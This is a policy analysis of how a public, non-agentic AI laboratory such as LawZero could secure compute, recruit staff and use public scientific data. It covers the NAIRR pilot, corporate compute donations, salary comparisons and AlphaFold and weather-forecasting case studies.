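In January 2023 a federal task force recommended spending $2.6 billion over six years on a National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which would give academics computing and data for AI research. Congress has not yet passed a law establishing it. The NSF instead launched a two-year pilot in January 2024 with other agencies and about 25 companies and non-profits. The pilot's organisers expected tens of millions of dollars from the agencies and a similar amount from the private sector, according to Fierce Sensors' *NAIRR pilot gets $30M from Nvidia, $20M from Azure*.

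Researchers asked for nearly 100 million GPU-hours in the first year, according to *One Year In*, a report by OpenMined, one of the non-profit partners. That is 17 times what NVIDIA's 1,000 node-months would supply.

The pilot had served about 900 research teams and educators by September 2026, when the NSF awarded $35 million over five years for a permanent operations centre in San Diego (Bruch, *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*, 2026). The centre will run a national portal, support users and coordinate the organisations that provide computing. The rules in NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025) bar it from spending the award on buying or running the computers that researchers use. Those computers will have to come from other federal programmes or from private partners, 28 of which were contributing by September 2026.

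The NSF is following the same approach in a newer $100 million programme for up to ten regional computing hubs. The NSF says it will pay for coordination, training and course development, while states, universities, philanthropists and companies contribute to the machines. The American government has set up a fairly durable organisation for distributing compute, but part of the supply still depends on donors.

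The U.S. Senate's *CREATE AI Act* (2026), now before Congress, would make NAIRR permanent and require its managers to set up a process for accepting gifts in kind. They would only have to publish a summary of the categories of resources available, so taxpayers might not learn what a gift was worth or what conditions came with it. The House Science Committee has approved its own version, but none of the 11 AI bills it cleared over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

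### NVIDIA's gifts to Ai2 and LawZero

NAIRR divides its computing among hundreds of teams. The 2025 award to Ai2 is closer to what a laboratory building non-agentic AI would need, because it gives $152 million to one developer. The NSF is providing $75 million and NVIDIA $77 million, but the NSF did not say how much of NVIDIA's share is cash, chips or services.

Ai2 had its new cluster running in May 2026, nine months after the award. The cluster uses NVIDIA B300 systems, and the cloud company Cirrascale helps manage it. Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) estimates that exploratory work can take 82% of a training effort, which is within the range for commercial laboratories. Ai2 publishes much of that work so that other laboratories don't have to repeat it. If NVIDIA's $77 million contribution were all computing time valued at $2 per H100-hour, it would amount to 38 million H100-hours over five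 years. Using the 18% left after exploratory work for one final run would give about 10^25 FLOP, half of GPT-4's training compute.

LawZero revealed much less about the gift it announced on 27 July 2026. It said the computing would be essential for training and evaluating core parts of Scientist AI "at scale", but gave no amount, type of chip, end date or conditions. The amount makes a big difference to what LawZero can do. Comparing Scientist AI with an ordinary model at 10 billion parameters could take about 6 million GPU-hours. A gift as large as NVIDIA's node-months for NAIRR would cover nearly all of that, while one as large as Voltage Park's would cover only the ordinary model.

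### Strings, shortages and software

OpenAI faced most of these problems when it was still a small non-profit. In September 2016, Microsoft offered it $60 million of Azure computing for $10 million, and in return wanted OpenAI to use and promote Microsoft's own software for training neural networks. Elon Musk objected strongly, according to emails that became public through his lawsuit against OpenAI. Microsoft then offered $50 million of computing without the promotion requirement, but either side could end the agreement at any time. Sam Altman had explained that his team wanted a contract to be sure of getting the machines, and the new terms did not guarantee that.

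A reliable supply of compute matters more when chips are scarce. In November 2025 NVIDIA's finance chief, Colette Kress, said "the clouds are sold out". Two months later Ellen Zegura, who leads computer science at the NSF, said the agency would be "priced out" of the very highest end, according to FedScoop's *NSF's AI agenda*. She thought researchers could manage one level down, as long as they stayed within "shooting distance" of the top. Both remarks suggest that a laboratory would struggle to replace donated compute if it lost it, though neither shows that a donor has withdrawn a gift.

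Donated compute can also expire before the laboratory has used it. In August 2025 Microsoft offered up to three NAIRR projects as much as $3.5 million each in Azure credits, to be used by 15 June 2026, according to UCF's *New NAIRR Deep Partnership Opportunity with Microsoft Azure* (2025). At $3.40 per A100-hour, a project would have had to run about 145 A100s continuously from the day of the announcement to spend the full amount. If the team spent half that time hiring staff and preparing data, it would have needed twice as many.

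Software can tie a project to its donor even after the gift ends. EleutherAI, a volunteer research group, wrote its first library for training language models to run on Google's processors, which Google lent it for free. When it moved to NVIDIA processors, it wrote a second library. Ai2 avoided this problem with its first OLMo model in 2024 by training one version on AMD processors in Finland and another on NVIDIA processors. The two performed almost equally well. A laboratory can therefore switch processors, but switching is much easier if it has planned for it.

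Donors sometimes set conditions on the research. OpenAI offered NAIRR up to $1 million in credits for using its models, but only for work on AI safety, evaluations and the effects of AI on society. LawZero's subject would qualify, but OpenAI's usual terms forbid customers from using its models' outputs to develop competing models. If those terms applied to donated credits, LawZero might not be able to use the credits to rewrite its training text, which is probably the most useful thing it could do with them. It could avoid this problem by using an open-weight model with a permissive licence. Google's free processor programme expects researchers to share their results publicly, which is a more welcome condition.

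### When the donor sells agents

Microsoft owned about 27% of OpenAI after the October 2025 restructuring, and a month later NVIDIA agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic. Both donors therefore profit when those companies' agents sell well. Microsoft's offer to NAIRR projects included access to Microsoft Discovery, its platform for using agents in research. A non-agentic project could have ignored the platform and spent the credits on ordinary computing, but the gift also helped Microsoft find users for its agents.

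Ai2 uses its publicly supported cluster for a wide range of models, including agents that search for information and learn from earlier attempts. There is no sign that NVIDIA asked for the agents, and Ai2 had its own reasons to work on them.

The best-known case of suspected interference involves money, not compute. New America, a think tank in Washington, had received more than $21 million from Google, Eric Schmidt and his family's foundation. In 2017 it parted with a research team that had praised a European fine against Google. The team's leader blamed pressure from Google, but Google and New America both denied that there had been any. It is hard for outsiders to establish whether a donor interfered in cases like this, and a laboratory may avoid offending a donor without being asked.

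NVIDIA has less reason than Microsoft to object to what LawZero builds. A widely used guardrail would need many processors, which NVIDIA could also sell. NVIDIA would have more reason to object if Scientist AI gave governments grounds to restrict agents, because it could then lose some of its largest customers' business.

### Reasons to accept

Donated cloud time can be available years before an appropriation. NAIRR's pilot started a year after the task force reported, while Congress is still debating the law. Public budgets are not especially secure either. The White House requested $3.9 billion for the NSF in 2026, Congress provided $8.75 billion, and the White House then requested about $4 billion for 2027, according to ASME's *Trump Administration FY 2027 Budget Request Reiterates Proposals for Research Cuts*. A laboratory that refused corporate gifts to protect its independence might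 depend instead on a budget that could be cut in half.

Chipmakers also have a lasting reason to donate compute. Google and Amazon, two of NVIDIA's largest customers, design their own AI chips, so NVIDIA benefits when many other laboratories, whatever they build, train on its hardware.

Owning machines would not make a laboratory independent of these companies either. Isambard-AI in Britain and Alps in Switzerland both use NVIDIA chips, and LawZero's planned cluster will probably need chips from NVIDIA or one of its few rivals. But ownership reduces the supplier's power, because a seller cannot take back chips it has delivered, while a cloud provider can close an account in the middle of a training run.

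Donated compute can still cost the public money. The NSF gave the San Diego Supercomputer Center a separate grant to provide IT support to researchers using NVIDIA's donated cloud, according to UC San Diego's *San Diego Supercomputer Center Receives NSF Grant to Enable AI Research*.

### What to put in the contract

A laboratory should ask for a commitment of several years, stated in hours on a named type of chip, because a donor who pledges a dollar amount is free to choose the price. The contract should let the laboratory move to newer chips as they come out and set how many processors it can use at once. It should also require at least six months' notice before the donor withdraws, which is long enough to finish a 90-day run and start looking for replacement compute.

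Publishing the terms of a compute donation would let outsiders judge how much the recipient depends on the donor. The most important terms are the number of hours, the end date, any limits on training data or publication, and a statement that the donor has no say in the choice of research. LawZero could publish these for NVIDIA's gift without revealing anything about its methods. Congress could require the same disclosures by adding a sentence or two to the CREATE AI Act.

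A second supplier is only useful if the laboratory's software runs on that supplier's machines. The laboratory can test this every year by training the same small model on both suppliers' machines, as Ai2 did on a larger scale. Training a 1-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens takes about 420 H100-hours, so the NVIDIA run would cost under $1,000. The test would not reveal every problem that appears when thousands of processors work together.

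The strongest protection is to pay for the essential work and use donations only to do more of it. LawZero can afford this for now, because its comparison at 10 billion parameters would take only a small part of its government grant. But the final run for a non-agentic counterpart to Grok 4 could cost more than the whole grant. In that case, LawZero would need either more public money before the run or a donor to cover part of the essential work.

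## Can a public laboratory hire the people it needs?

LawZero had about 40 staff in July 2026 and hopes eventually to have more than 300. Many of the people it needs could earn several times as much at an AI company. Britain has shown that a government can recruit good AI researchers anyway, at least to test models. Engineers who have managed the largest training runs will be much harder to hire, so a public laboratory may have to train its own.

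### Skills learned inside a few companies

The scarcest engineers are probably those who can keep tens of thousands of processors working on one model. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100 processors, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one for every 50,000 processor-hours. At that rate, a run on the 11,400 processors that the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) might have would stop every four and a half hours, and a run on 100,000 would stop every half hour. If each stop lasted ten minutes, the smaller run would lose 4% of its time and the larger one 25%. Engineers have to find the faulty processor and restart the job within minutes, and few people outside the largest companies have done that on 100,000 processors. Juijn and colleagues expect that a public laboratory would have to hire its head of infrastructure from a large technology company.

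Data teams decide which web pages to keep, how to remove duplicates, and how much code and mathematics to mix with ordinary prose. Ai2 and Hugging Face publish their recipes, but the leading companies mostly keep theirs secret. Their secrecy matters somewhat less to LawZero, because nobody has yet built the pipeline it needs for rewriting text as attributed claims.

Researchers also have to judge which results from small experiments will hold in a large run, and a mistake can waste most of a public grant. In 2020, OpenAI researchers concluded from fairly small models that a developer with more compute should use most of it for a bigger model. DeepMind later trained more than 400 models and found that the amount of text should grow in proportion to the model, at about 20 tokens per parameter. People inside DeepMind knew this before it was published in late March 2022, about two weeks after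 BigScience had started training BLOOM on two tokens per parameter. By DeepMind's rule, BLOOM should have had a third as many parameters and three times as much text.

A team can learn much of this without hiring from the leading labs. A 2025 study by the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford, found that more than half of DeepSeek's researchers had never studied or worked outside China. But DeepSeek's parent company, a hedge fund, had bought about 10,000 A100 GPUs by 2022, so its engineers had a large cluster to learn on.

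An expert is also worth more on a larger cluster. An engineer who raises utilisation from 40% to 42% saves about $31 million on a $650 million training run, but only $1–2 million on the $17–43 million run that LawZero might afford. Companies may pay an expert more than the expert saves them. The Chinese commentator 宁明亮 (2026) argues in *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里* that companies bid according to what they would lose if a rival hired the person. A public laboratory doesn't need to keep experts away from rivals, but it has to compete with employers who pay to do so.

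### Company pay and public pay

Anthropic spent $1.711 billion on about 5,300 employees between July and September 2026, according to Teknófilo's *Anthropic gasta más de 95.000 € al mes por empleado*. That is an annual rate of $1.29 million per person, about two-thirds of it in shares. The true average is probably higher, because the calculation uses end-of-quarter headcount and Anthropic is growing quickly.

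The figure also leaves out a large class of share awards that Anthropic will count as an expense only once it goes public. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus* puts the future expense for these awards at $23.7 billion, spread over about 2.1 years on average. Split evenly among 5,300 people, that would add about $2.1 million each per year. The rough total of $3.4 million is close to what OpenAI pays in London.

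OpenAI's British company spent £258 million on an average of 110 staff in 2025, according to Világgazdaság's *Brutális összegeket fizet az OpenAI Londonban* (2026). That is about $3.1 million each, more than double the 2024 average, as Infobae's *Cuánto gana un empleado de OpenAI en Reino Unido* (2026) reported. The average includes sales and policy staff, who presumably earn less than the researchers.

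| | Cash and benefits | Shares | Total per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI in London, average, 2025 | $1.1 million | $2.0 million | $3.1 million |
| Anthropic, average, July–September 2026 | $0.46 million | $0.83 million | $1.29 million |
| CFG's "CERN for AI", assumed average | $0.58 million | None | $0.58 million |
| UK AI Security Institute, maximum below senior leaders, 2026 | $0.20 million | None | $0.20 million |
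| US federal general pay scale, maximum, 2025 | $0.20 million | None | $0.20 million |

The last two rows are salaries only. The others include at least some of the employer's other costs.

CFG's assumption of €500,000 per person is therefore generous for a public employer. It is more than Anthropic spends per head on cash and benefits, but less than half of Anthropic's total compensation per head. The money might go further in Europe. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, told the Financial Times that one Silicon Valley software engineer costs as much as three or four equally good ones in Europe, according to Xataka's *OpenAI ha tenido que hacer públicos sus salarios de Reino Unido*. That probably holds for most engineers, but those who could move to OpenAI's London office could earn much more there.

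A few researchers are out of reach at any plausible public salary. Meta offered some senior recruits hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025, and in rare cases up to $1 billion, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Outpaces Tech Companies With $1.5 Million Stock Compensation Per Employee*.

### What a team would cost

The lowest rate in the next table, $250,000, is the UK institute's maximum salary plus about 30% for pensions and payroll taxes. The other two are CFG's average and Anthropic's.

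| Team | At $250,000 each | At $575,000 each | At $1.29 million each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 people | $25 million | $58 million | $129 million |
| 300 people | $75 million | $173 million | $387 million |
| 1,000 people | $250 million | $575 million | $1.29 billion |

Whether these sums are large depends on how much the laboratory spends on compute. EFAI's 100 million GPU-hours a year would cost about $200 million to rent, a 100-megawatt site costs around $1 billion a year, and a one-gigawatt site costs about $8.5 billion. The table shows staff costs as a share of combined spending on staff and compute at CFG's average pay, with the share at Anthropic's average pay in brackets.

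| Team | With $200 million of compute | With $1 billion | With $8.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 people | 22% (39%) | 5% (11%) | 1% (1%) |
| 300 people | 46% (66%) | 15% (28%) | 2% (4%) |
| 1,000 people | 74% (87%) | 37% (56%) | 6% (13%) |

Paying 1,000 people at Anthropic's rate instead of CFG's would add $715 million a year. That would raise the budget of a laboratory with a gigawatt data centre by only 8%, but it would nearly double the budget of one with $200 million of compute. A small laboratory could instead pay high salaries to just a few people, but 20 engineers at OpenAI's average London pay would still cost $62 million a year, or 29% of the C$300 million (about US$216 million) that LawZero may receive from Canada and Germany together.

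AI agents may reduce the number of engineers a laboratory needs. Rai reported in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026. The figure comes from the company's own prospectus, and lines of code are a poor measure of useful work. This help would also be expensive. In April, Anthropic's use of Claude, valued at the prices customers pay, exceeded its monthly staff costs (excluding shares) for the first time, and that use has grown a lot since. A laboratory that bought as much help per employee at list price would spend at least as much on it as on cash pay.

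### Who has taken a public job

The best evidence that governments can recruit comes from the UK AI Security Institute. An undated early version of its website mentioned over 30 technical staff, and the institute now has more than 100. They include people who worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, led OpenAI's governance team, and its interim director came from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. Staff below the senior leaders can earn up to £145,000. Many turned down or left multimillion-dollar packages for what some called a "tour of duty", according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

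The institute did this despite civil-service rules that reduce the number of people it can hire. Applicants for one research post need a security clearance that requires at least two years of residence in Britain, according to the AI Security Institute's *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness*. The institute has an unusually secure budget for a body of its kind, about £66 million a year according to Mint's *AI oversight*. In October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million (The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*).

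But the institute tests other developers' frontier models and doesn't train its own. Its success in hiring suggests that LawZero could recruit people to design tests, study honesty or run experiments on small models. It is much weaker evidence that LawZero could recruit engineers who can run a cluster of 100,000 chips. A tour of duty is also a bad fit for a project that may need the same people for five years.

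LawZero started with 15 people and steadily added about 25 more over its first 13 months. To reach 100 by mid-2027, it would have to hire about 60 people in a year, more than twice its pace so far. It has not published its pay scale, so outsiders can't tell how much pay its staff gave up to join.

Many researchers who leave companies over safety do not join public laboratories, even though they seem like natural recruits. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 with a public warning and said he might study poetry. In October, one of OpenAI's safety leaders quit and called its culture "broken", according to Infobae, which did not mention a new employer. Of those who left OpenAI earlier, Jan Leike joined Anthropic, Ilya Sutskever founded a company that soon raised billions of dollars, and Miles Brundage set up a non-profit that works on auditing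 AI companies. None of these people went to a public laboratory that trains models, though these are only a few well-known cases.

Universities have long been losing AI researchers to industry. According to Stanford University's AI Index, 41% of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada took jobs in industry in 2011, and about the same share stayed in academia. By 2022, 71% went to industry and 20% to academia. Europe also loses researchers to other countries. Juijn and colleagues cite figures showing that 71% of AI researchers who attended graduate school in Europe still work there, while more than 13% have left for the United States.

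A small laboratory can also lose a whole team at once. In 2015, Uber hired about 40 people from a robotics centre at Carnegie Mellon University. In 2025, Anthropic hired the three founders and most of the engineers and researchers of HumanLoop, a start-up from University College London, according to City AM's *Anthropic*.

### Can compute or a mission make up for lower pay?

Juijn and colleagues argue that compute attracts talent, and that academics have joined companies largely to test their ideas at a larger scale. The companies also offered them far more money, so their departures alone don't show whether scale or money mattered more.

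A laboratory's ability to recruit depends partly on how much compute it can give each researcher. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025 and used roughly half for research and development. With about 4,000 employees, it had the equivalent of around 210 H100s per employee for that work. If LawZero builds a cluster of 3,500 chips and employs 100 people, it will have 35 chips per employee. A 2024 survey by Apoorv Khandelwal and colleagues found that academics typically had between one and eight chips. Compute could therefore help LawZero recruit from universities, but an OpenAI researcher would have to give up most of their compute to join.

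A lot of compute doesn't stop people from leaving, either. Meta owns one of the world's largest collections of AI chips, yet it hired 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785, according to data that 宁明亮 cites. The same data put the median tenure of Anthropic's researchers at only 0.8 years, but that is largely because of hiring. Anthropic's research staff grew by about 150% over the year, so most of them had to be recent arrivals.

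The Centre for Future Generations argues in its *Response to the call for evidence on a European strategy for AI* that compute and autonomy were essential to the UK institute's recruitment. The institute also offers early access to unreleased models and a chance to influence governments, and nobody has measured how much each of these matters to recruits. Its staff clearly accept much lower pay in exchange for some combination of them.

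People who join a public laboratory for its mission may also have to give up shares in AI companies, and those shares have become more valuable. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, sold his stake in Anthropic after joining, to avoid a conflict of interest. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and by May 2026 investors were discussing a valuation of $900 billion. A $10,000 stake bought at the earlier valuation would have grown to about $2.25 million, before allowing for newly issued shares.

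Companies can offer a mission as well as money. OpenAI advertised a job preparing for severe AI risks at $555,000 a year plus shares. Anthropic asks applicants how they would react if it stopped its research for safety reasons and its shares became worthless, according to *Anthropic déclare des dépenses de personnel de 1,7 milliard de dollars*. One candidate admitted he would not be happy. A public laboratory would probably appeal most to people who think the companies' safety work is inadequate, or who have already made enough money. Anthropic's stock-market listing could give many more people enough money, but most of its share awards take four years to vest, which gives employees a reason to stay.

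### Paying above the public scale

Governments can pay specialists more without abandoning their pay scales. In job adverts from 2025, the UK institute's top research level combined an ordinary civil-service salary of £68,770 with a technical allowance of £76,230. The total, £145,000, was just below the £150,000 at which Treasury rules had for years required a minister to approve a new appointment. The US Department of Energy goes further by having contractors run nearly all its national laboratories, so most scientists there aren't federal employees or on the federal pay scale.

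A company can also pay the specialists. Meta gave $1 million for a group of AI fellows to spend a year working on British public services, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Top British AI expertise to help spark renewal of public services*. Accepting such money from Meta would create the same conflict of interest as accepting donated compute if the laboratory's work might lead to restrictions on Meta's products.

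High public salaries are unpopular. Britain's prime minister earns roughly £170,000, and newspapers routinely compare other officials' pay with that. HS2, the state-owned company building a high-speed railway, paid its chief executive more than £600,000 a year, and critics repeatedly cited this as the cost of the line rose. A minister would have to defend similar salaries for AI engineers, possibly for years before the engineers produced anything the public could see.

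Unequal pay can also cause disputes inside a laboratory. At the Joint European Torus, a fusion experiment near Oxford, British staff earned much less than colleagues on European contracts who did similar work. Some of the British staff sued, and a European court ruled in their favour in 1996. A joint AI laboratory that borrowed researchers from national institutes could face the same complaint.

The Centre for Future Generations wants the EU's RAISE institute to be independent of the European Commission, perhaps as a Joint Undertaking, so that it can offer competitive wages. That legal form may not be enough, because EU staff rules, including the pay scales, apply to existing Joint Undertakings such as EuroHPC. Lawmakers would probably have to write an exemption. EFAI may have more freedom, because a separate non-profit company will employ its researchers.

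LawZero isn't part of any civil service, but its funders can limit what it pays. Germany generally forbids organisations funded mainly by federal grants from paying their staff more than comparable federal employees. Parliament relaxed this rule in 2023 for SPRIND, the federal agency for breakthrough innovation, after complaints that the rule made hiring difficult. Neither LawZero nor the German government has said whether the rule applies to Germany's €100 million share of the grant. If it does, an exemption like SPRIND's could help LawZero more than a somewhat larger grant restricted to chips.

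## Is publicly held scientific data an advantage?

A public laboratory has to compete with richer companies for engineers and chips, but governments have already funded much of the world's scientific data, including most of the large archives of protein structures, genomes, weather and particle collisions. A system meant to explain the world should gain more from these data than a chatbot does. Two of the best-known successes of AI in science, predicting the shapes of proteins and forecasting the weather, depended on public archives. However, these archives are open to everyone, and companies led in both fields.

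### Why measurements suit a predictor

In Bengio and colleagues' design, a measurement with a known instrument, date and method can enter the training data as a fact, while most web text enters only as claims whose truth the Predictor must estimate. Training on measurements could therefore avoid most of the extra compute needed to explain claims.

The Predictor can also check claims against measurements, which will matter more if scientific papers become less reliable. *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons* (Williams, 2026) cites research that found more than 10,000 untrustworthy biomedical articles published in 2025.

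Few scientific records are raw measurements, though. An entry in the Protein Data Bank (PDB), the world's archive of protein structures, is usually a model of the atoms that researchers fitted to X-ray or microscope data. ERA5, the European record of past weather, is a reanalysis, made by running a weather model over past decades and correcting it with observations. ERA5 has a known warm bias in the lower stratosphere from 2000 to 2006, according to *AIFS-SUBS* (2026). If engineers marked every ERA5 temperature as a fact, the Predictor would learn that error. If they instead recorded each temperature as an estimate by ERA5, the Predictor could learn when to discount it.

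Forecasters may eventually need reanalysis less. *Adding Land Variables to the AIFS and introduction to Direct Observation Prediction* (Pinnington, 2026) describes work on forecasting the weather directly from observations.

### What governments hold

The PDB held 246,905 structures on 1 January 2026, according to RCSB PDB's *Time-stamped Copies of PDB and EMDB Archives* (2026), and passed 250,000 by the end of February (RCSB PDB, 2026). The first two rows of the table use the January figures. The other sizes are rounded from commonly quoted figures.

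| Store | Size | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Protein Data Bank | 1.6 terabytes | Anyone, for any purpose |
| Electron microscopy archive (EMDB) | 28 terabytes | Anyone, for any purpose |
| Sequence Read Archive (DNA and RNA) | About 50 million billion letters | Mostly open; approval needed for much human data |
| UK Biobank (genomes and health data) | 500,000 volunteers | Approved researchers, for a fee |
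| ERA5 | Several petabytes | Anyone who credits the source |
| CERN's collision data | About an exabyte | A few petabytes are open; the rest is for the experiments' own members |
| Rubin Observatory (astronomy) | About 20 terabytes a night | Scientists in the US, Chile and partner groups for two years, then everyone |
| English health records | About 57 million people | Approved projects on secure systems |
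| Unpublished national-laboratory results | Unknown | Often only the laboratory itself |

There are also many smaller archives. *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* (2026) describes government-funded collections of brain recordings that neuroscientists built to share with each other. AI developers now combine them to train general models of brain activity.

The last two rows of the table are the most interesting for a laboratory that wants data its rivals lack. *From Pilots to Production* (2026) lists reasons hospitals and national laboratories can't simply pool their data, including privacy law, export controls and classification. It recommends federated training, in which each institution trains a copy of the model on its own data and shares only the parameter changes. The US Genesis Mission plans a common platform for scientific data.

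### Bytes are not tokens

Apertus, the Swiss public model, was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or 60 terabytes of text at about four bytes per token. That is around 38 times the size of the PDB, but CERN's exabyte is over 16,000 times the size of Apertus's training text. These differences in size are a poor guide to how much a model could learn from the data.

The PDB's 1.6 terabytes include the same atomic coordinates in up to three file formats, and many entries describe nearly identical proteins. Researchers have determined the structures of about 100,000 different proteins. If each has 300 amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, the archive gives the positions of 30 million amino acids. Apertus's text has 500,000 times as many tokens.

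Weather datasets contain far more numbers, but most of these add little because the temperature in one place is usually close to the temperature 30 kilometres away or six hours earlier. The European weather centre's AI model uses about 100 variables at some 540,000 points on the globe. At four readings a day from 1979 to 2022, that comes to about 3.5 trillion numbers. Its developers trained it on the whole record about 65 times, whereas language models are usually trained on most of their text only once or a few times.

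Particle collisions are even more repetitive. Physicists record billions of them to measure a few quantities very precisely, and a model would learn little else from the billionth collision. At four bytes per token, a 10-billion-parameter model would also need 1.5 × 10^28 FLOP to read the whole exabyte once, three times what the largest training runs may use at the end of 2026.

A small archive can also be more useful than its size suggests. Web text rarely comes with answers to check against, but Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) report in *Does Learning Protein Folding Generalize to Broader Reasoning?* that one solved protein structure yields thousands of statements that a program can check exactly.

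Governments hold much less text than measurement data. *MixtureVitae* (2025), an open training set, includes about 11 billion tokens from the websites of American state and local governments and other non-federal bodies, or 0.07% of the amount used to train Apertus. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) gathered eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text from many kinds of sources, perhaps two trillion tokens. A single web snapshot from December 2024 takes up 400 terabytes before cleaning, according to *Position* (2025). A public laboratory would therefore still need the web to build a general model.

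### AlphaFold

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Finding that shape in a laboratory can take months or years. DeepMind trained its AlphaFold 2 model on structures released in the Protein Data Bank (PDB) up to April 2018. The model also used databases of billions of protein sequences, most of them from proteins whose shapes nobody had measured. The sequences help because two amino acids that tend to change together during evolution are often close to each other in the folded protein. DeepMind (2020) lists the databases on a slide and describes them as "all publicly available data".

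*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports the results of a 2020 blind test on proteins whose structures were not yet public. AlphaFold 2's median error in the position of the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom (about 1.4 ångströms), compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next-best method.

The other teams could use the same archives, so AlphaFold's lead came from DeepMind's better method rather than from the data. Jumper and colleagues built knowledge of geometry into the network and also trained it on its own most confident predictions for about 350,000 further sequences.

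A university could have afforded the final training run. It took 128 cores of Google's TPU v3 processors about 11 days, which would have cost roughly $34,000 at Google's list price at the time. DeepMind also needed several such runs, many experiments and a team of well-paid researchers. The PDB's managers estimate that repeating all the experiments behind the archive would cost about $21 billion, or an average of $100,000 per structure, which is about three times the cost of one training run.

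Both the public and the company benefited. DeepMind published the model and, with a European public institute, released more than 200 million predicted structures for free. Its parent company also founded Isomorphic Labs, which in 2024 signed deals worth up to almost $3 billion with two drug companies. Timmerman Report's *Harell Data Debuts With $15M To Change Incentives* (2026) points out that the scientists who had filled the archive received nothing from AlphaFold. However, public funders had already paid for most of their work.

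DeepMind placed more restrictions on AlphaFold 3 in 2024. The terms of use for the model's parameters and predictions, cited in *Same Seed, Different Top Prediction* (2026), forbid commercial use. But the PDB was still open, so others could build similar models. MIT researchers released Boltz-1 for any use about six months after DeepMind's paper. *Folding, Reasoning, and Scaling with Open-source Drug Discovery Engine* (2026) thanks the teams behind two more open projects, Protenix and OpenFold, for sharing their code and some of their training data.

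### Weather forecasts from ERA5

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), a public body funded by its member states, produced ERA5. Conventional forecasting models solve the equations of physics for the whole atmosphere. An AI model instead learns from past weather how the atmosphere is likely to change over the next few hours, then uses each prediction as input for the next to forecast further ahead.

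NVIDIA, Huawei and DeepMind all published AI models trained on ERA5 in 2022. DeepMind reported that its model, GraphCast, beat ECMWF's main physics-based forecast on about 90% of 1,380 measures. ECMWF then built its own model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), and began trial runs in October 2023. *MAUSAM* (2025) reports that GraphCast and an early version of AIFS were trained in similar ways, both mainly on ERA5.

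AIFS became fully operational in February 2025. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2025) reports that training took about three days on Leonardo, one of the EU's public supercomputers. The paper's description implies that training used about 64 A100 processors, for a total of about 4,600 GPU-hours. At the specialist cloud price of $1.30 per GPU-hour, that would cost about $6,000.

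AIFS's errors are 5–15% smaller than the physics model's for most variables, according to ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback*. For rain, it gives up to a day more warning. It predicts the paths of tropical cyclones better but tends to underestimate their strength. It also uses a coarser grid, at 31 kilometres compared with the physics model's nine. These figures come from ECMWF itself, but it has little reason to make its own physics model look bad.

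National weather services can also use publicly held data to train competitive forecasting models. *Beyond Resolution* (2025) reports that Bris, a regional model trained on ERA5 and Nordic forecast data, already predicts temperature better than operational physics models.

The table converts processor time to FLOP at 40% utilisation, which is probably too generous for these networks.

| | AlphaFold 2 | GraphCast | AIFS |
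|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | DeepMind | DeepMind | ECMWF |
| Main public data | PDB and sequence databases | ERA5 | ERA5 |
| Processors | 128 TPU v3 cores for 11 days | 32 TPU v4 chips for four weeks | About 64 A100s for three days |
| FLOP | 3 × 10^21 | 8.5 × 10^21 | 2 × 10^21 |
| Accuracy | Median error of 0.96 Å, against 2.8 Å for the next best | Better than the physics model on about 90% of measures | Errors 5–15% below the physics model's |

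All three runs used less than 1/50,000 of the compute estimated for Grok 4.

The benefits of AI forecasting are spread widely. Companies can build products on ERA5 without paying for it, and the public gets better free forecasts. In October 2025, ECMWF also made its nine-kilometre physics forecasts free to redistribute without extra delay. The earlier free version had a grid of about 28 kilometres and arrived two hours later, according to Open-Meteo (2025).

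### A lead that rivals can copy

These cases show that a laboratory with a modest budget can lead a field, or nearly so, if somebody else has already paid for the data. But both fields were unusual in having a large, consistent archive, a clear quantity to predict and a fair test, all of which a collection of old laboratory notebooks lacks. Forecasters can check their work every day, and protein researchers had run blind tests since 1994.

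Open data also helped companies as much as public bodies, and perhaps more, because companies had the staff to use it first. That matters little if the public laboratory is building a tool for scientists, which is just as useful if a company has a similar one. It matters more if the laboratory is building a guardrail, which has to keep up with the agents it monitors, because companies can train those agents on the same archives.

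ECMWF produces new data every day, an advantage that is harder to copy. AIFS starts each forecast from an estimate of the current weather, which ECMWF's physics-based system produces from observations. The developers of AIFS-SUBS, a version for forecasts several weeks ahead, found that fine-tuning on this data made the model's accuracy depend on it, so they trained a second version only on ERA5.

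Governments could also help a non-agentic laboratory by having public laboratories run the experiments that Scientist AI suggests. A company could run experiments too, but it would have to build or rent the equipment, and few companies can afford a particle accelerator or a weather satellite.

### The price of closing an archive

Governments could instead close their archives to commercial AI developers. Williams, an astronomer, makes the strongest case for this. He compares AI companies to the landowners who fenced off England's common land, because the companies turn shared knowledge into private wealth. He also cites research that found training data would be the largest cost of a major language model if developers had to pay for it.

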